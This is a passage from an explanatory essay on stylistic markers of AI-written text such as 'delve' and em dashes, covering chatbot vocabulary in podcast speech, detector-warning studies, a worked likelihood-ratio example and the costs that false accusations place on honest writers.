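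However, a switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini would not fully explain the decline. If it had cut the extra "delves" at CHI by 81%, the 2026 rate would have been about 0.18, three times the actual figure. Authors may have deleted the rest, or still newer models may use the word even less often. Most likely, editing started the decline and newer models caused most of the later drop, but nobody has settled the question by comparing authors' AI drafts with their published papers.

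### Chatbot words in speech

People also pick up words from chatbots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined 737,083 hours of podcasts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which has since been extended with data up to April 2026. They used software to select unscripted conversations, in which a speaker can't paste in a model's sentence.

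The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT comes from a synthetic control, a combination of other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the control predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase.

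The pattern extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though only 13 of the increases were clear. "Underscore" became less common in speech while it spread through research papers, which is another reason to think that models put it in the papers.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether chatbots could change people's word choice. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The words were ordinary and the delay was short, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts.

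The podcasts also contain the best evidence that people avoid "delve" in their own speech. After mid-2024, its use fell below the level predicted had ChatGPT not existed, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample from all categories. The 35% estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 7% to 57%. If speakers had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to the predicted level, so the further drop suggests that some now avoid it.

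People can pick up a stylistic habit associated with AI writing without using AI to write anything, and probably without noticing. If they have read that the habit is seen as a sign of AI, they may later drop it.

### Writers who expect a detector

In an April 2026 study, Tabach tested whether a warning about detection changes how people write with a chatbot. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with Claude available to help. Tabach warned 12 of them that a detector would analyse their submissions and did not warn the other nine. He then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. The judges chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

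Tabach calculates that chance would produce such a result about once in 4,000 experiments. But he treats the 1,999 judgments as independent, though they all concern the same 41 texts by 21 people. Judges chose some texts about 30% of the time and others more than 70%, so a small difference between the groups could easily depend on who happened to be in each. He also assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random.

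One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, judges chose the warned writers' work about 52% of the time. Most people in both groups copied the chatbot's text almost word for word, and Tabach found no clear difference in style between the groups. The experiment is weak evidence that a warning makes people's writing seem more human, and it does not show that a warning stops them from using AI.

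### What happens when a sign becomes known

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and that a sign appears in 60% of those and 20% of the human ones. Then half of the students in each group hear about the sign and remove it. Finally, a company releases a model that uses it 80% less often:

| Stage | AI essays with the sign | Human essays with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Accusations that are correct |
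|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about the sign | 60 | 180 | 3 | 25% |
| Half of the students remove it | 30 | 90 | 3 | 25% |
| A new model uses it less | 6 | 90 | 0.6 | 6% |

The likelihood ratio stays the same at the second stage, because honest students and AI users drop the sign at the same rate. It falls when the model changes, because the update affects the essays of AI users who have never heard of the sign but not those of the 90 honest students. After that, a teacher who still relies on the sign is wrong 94% of the time, and every student she wrongly accuses didn't know about the rule. If honest students also picked up the sign from chatbots, as podcasters did with "delve", she would wrongly accuse more of them.

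"Delve" has roughly followed this path at CHI, where it is now no more common than before ChatGPT. The em dash has reached the third stage with GPT-5.4, which uses it less often than the average human essayist. But well-known signs don't always disappear. Kosch and colleagues found that dashes of all kinds at CHI rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. They treat the increase as provisional because it comes from a single year.

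Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, built a mathematical model of these choices. Each writer decides how much work to give an LLM and how much to edit the result, so as to maximise:

utility = quality − penalty if flagged − cost of writing by hand − cost of editing

One paper proves that a detector never increases the feature it looks for, but can backfire in other ways. Some writers use the LLM more because, once they are editing out one of its faults anyway, they have less reason to limit its share of the work. Others produce worse text because they give up help that would have improved it or spoil good sentences to avoid a flag.

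The proof assumes that writers know exactly what the detector penalises. Someone who has never heard of the rule can't respond to it, and McGraw could only guess what it was. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that far more stylistic words rose and then fell in frequency in computer science abstracts between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier three-year periods. They accept that newer models, rather than writers' caution, may have caused this.

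Researchers have also had to change how they measure AI use. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) relies on words whose use did not change after the publicity of early 2024. A word list that worked in 2024 would now miss much AI-assisted writing.

### What is lost, and who loses it

An honest writer who removes a sign of AI writing may lose something she chose for a reason, while an AI user loses little because the model produced it. Novelists and journalists, for example, have no exact substitute for the dash. In *You can blame me for all those em dashes in AI-generated text*, Stabiner considered removing the dashes from her new 63,000-word book, but found that commas would lose the slight pause she wanted and colons would be too emphatic. Editors face the same choice with other people's writing. *Dine ’n em-dash* calls it a "moral conundrum" whether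 to replace a well-used dash just to satisfy suspicious readers.

There is no sign yet that such choices have made prose poorer overall. Vocabulary in CHI papers became more varied after 2023, though some of that variety may have come from language models. The losses are easier to see in individual cases, such as Hogan's essay or the dissertation whose author held back.

These costs probably fall most heavily on people who already attract suspicion. Another commenter on Dead Language Society, who speaks English as a second language and has never used AI, wrote that three people on a dating app had asked if the commenter was real. The commenter suspected their careful word choice was the reason and became self-conscious about it. Yakura and colleagues warn that words like "delve" may come to suggest low skill or careless AI use, which would be a new risk for non-native speakers who learn formal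 English partly from chatbots. Chambers and Kelley cite research suggesting that false accusations may do more psychological harm to autistic people and people with ADHD, who are often especially sensitive to rejection.

### The case for refusing to adapt

Stabiner left every dash in her essay on purpose. She had considered adding a note to her book saying she had not used AI, but expected some readers to take the denial as a confession. In an NPR (2025) interview, Carla Zanoni, a journalist whose newsletter is called The Em Dash, urged younger people not to let technology determine how they write. She gives Emily Dickinson as an example of a writer whose dashes also confused readers.

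Stabiner's alternative is less convincing. She calls flat, characterless language the "dead giveaway" of a machine, but plenty of people write dull prose, and readers who applied her rule would accuse them instead.

Another reason to keep the sign is that when honest writers drop it, it becomes rarer in human prose and so stronger evidence against anyone who still uses it. At the second stage of the example, the likelihood ratio was 3. It would have been only 1.5 if all the honest students had kept the sign while half of the AI users removed it. If enough honest writers refused to drop it, readers might notice sooner that the rule was failing.

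But refusing also leaves twice as many honest students at risk from a teacher who still believes the rule, and some people can bear that risk more easily than others. Stabiner can point to more than 40 years of books full of em dashes, but a first-year student has no such record, and a ghostwriter's books are usually published under someone else's name.
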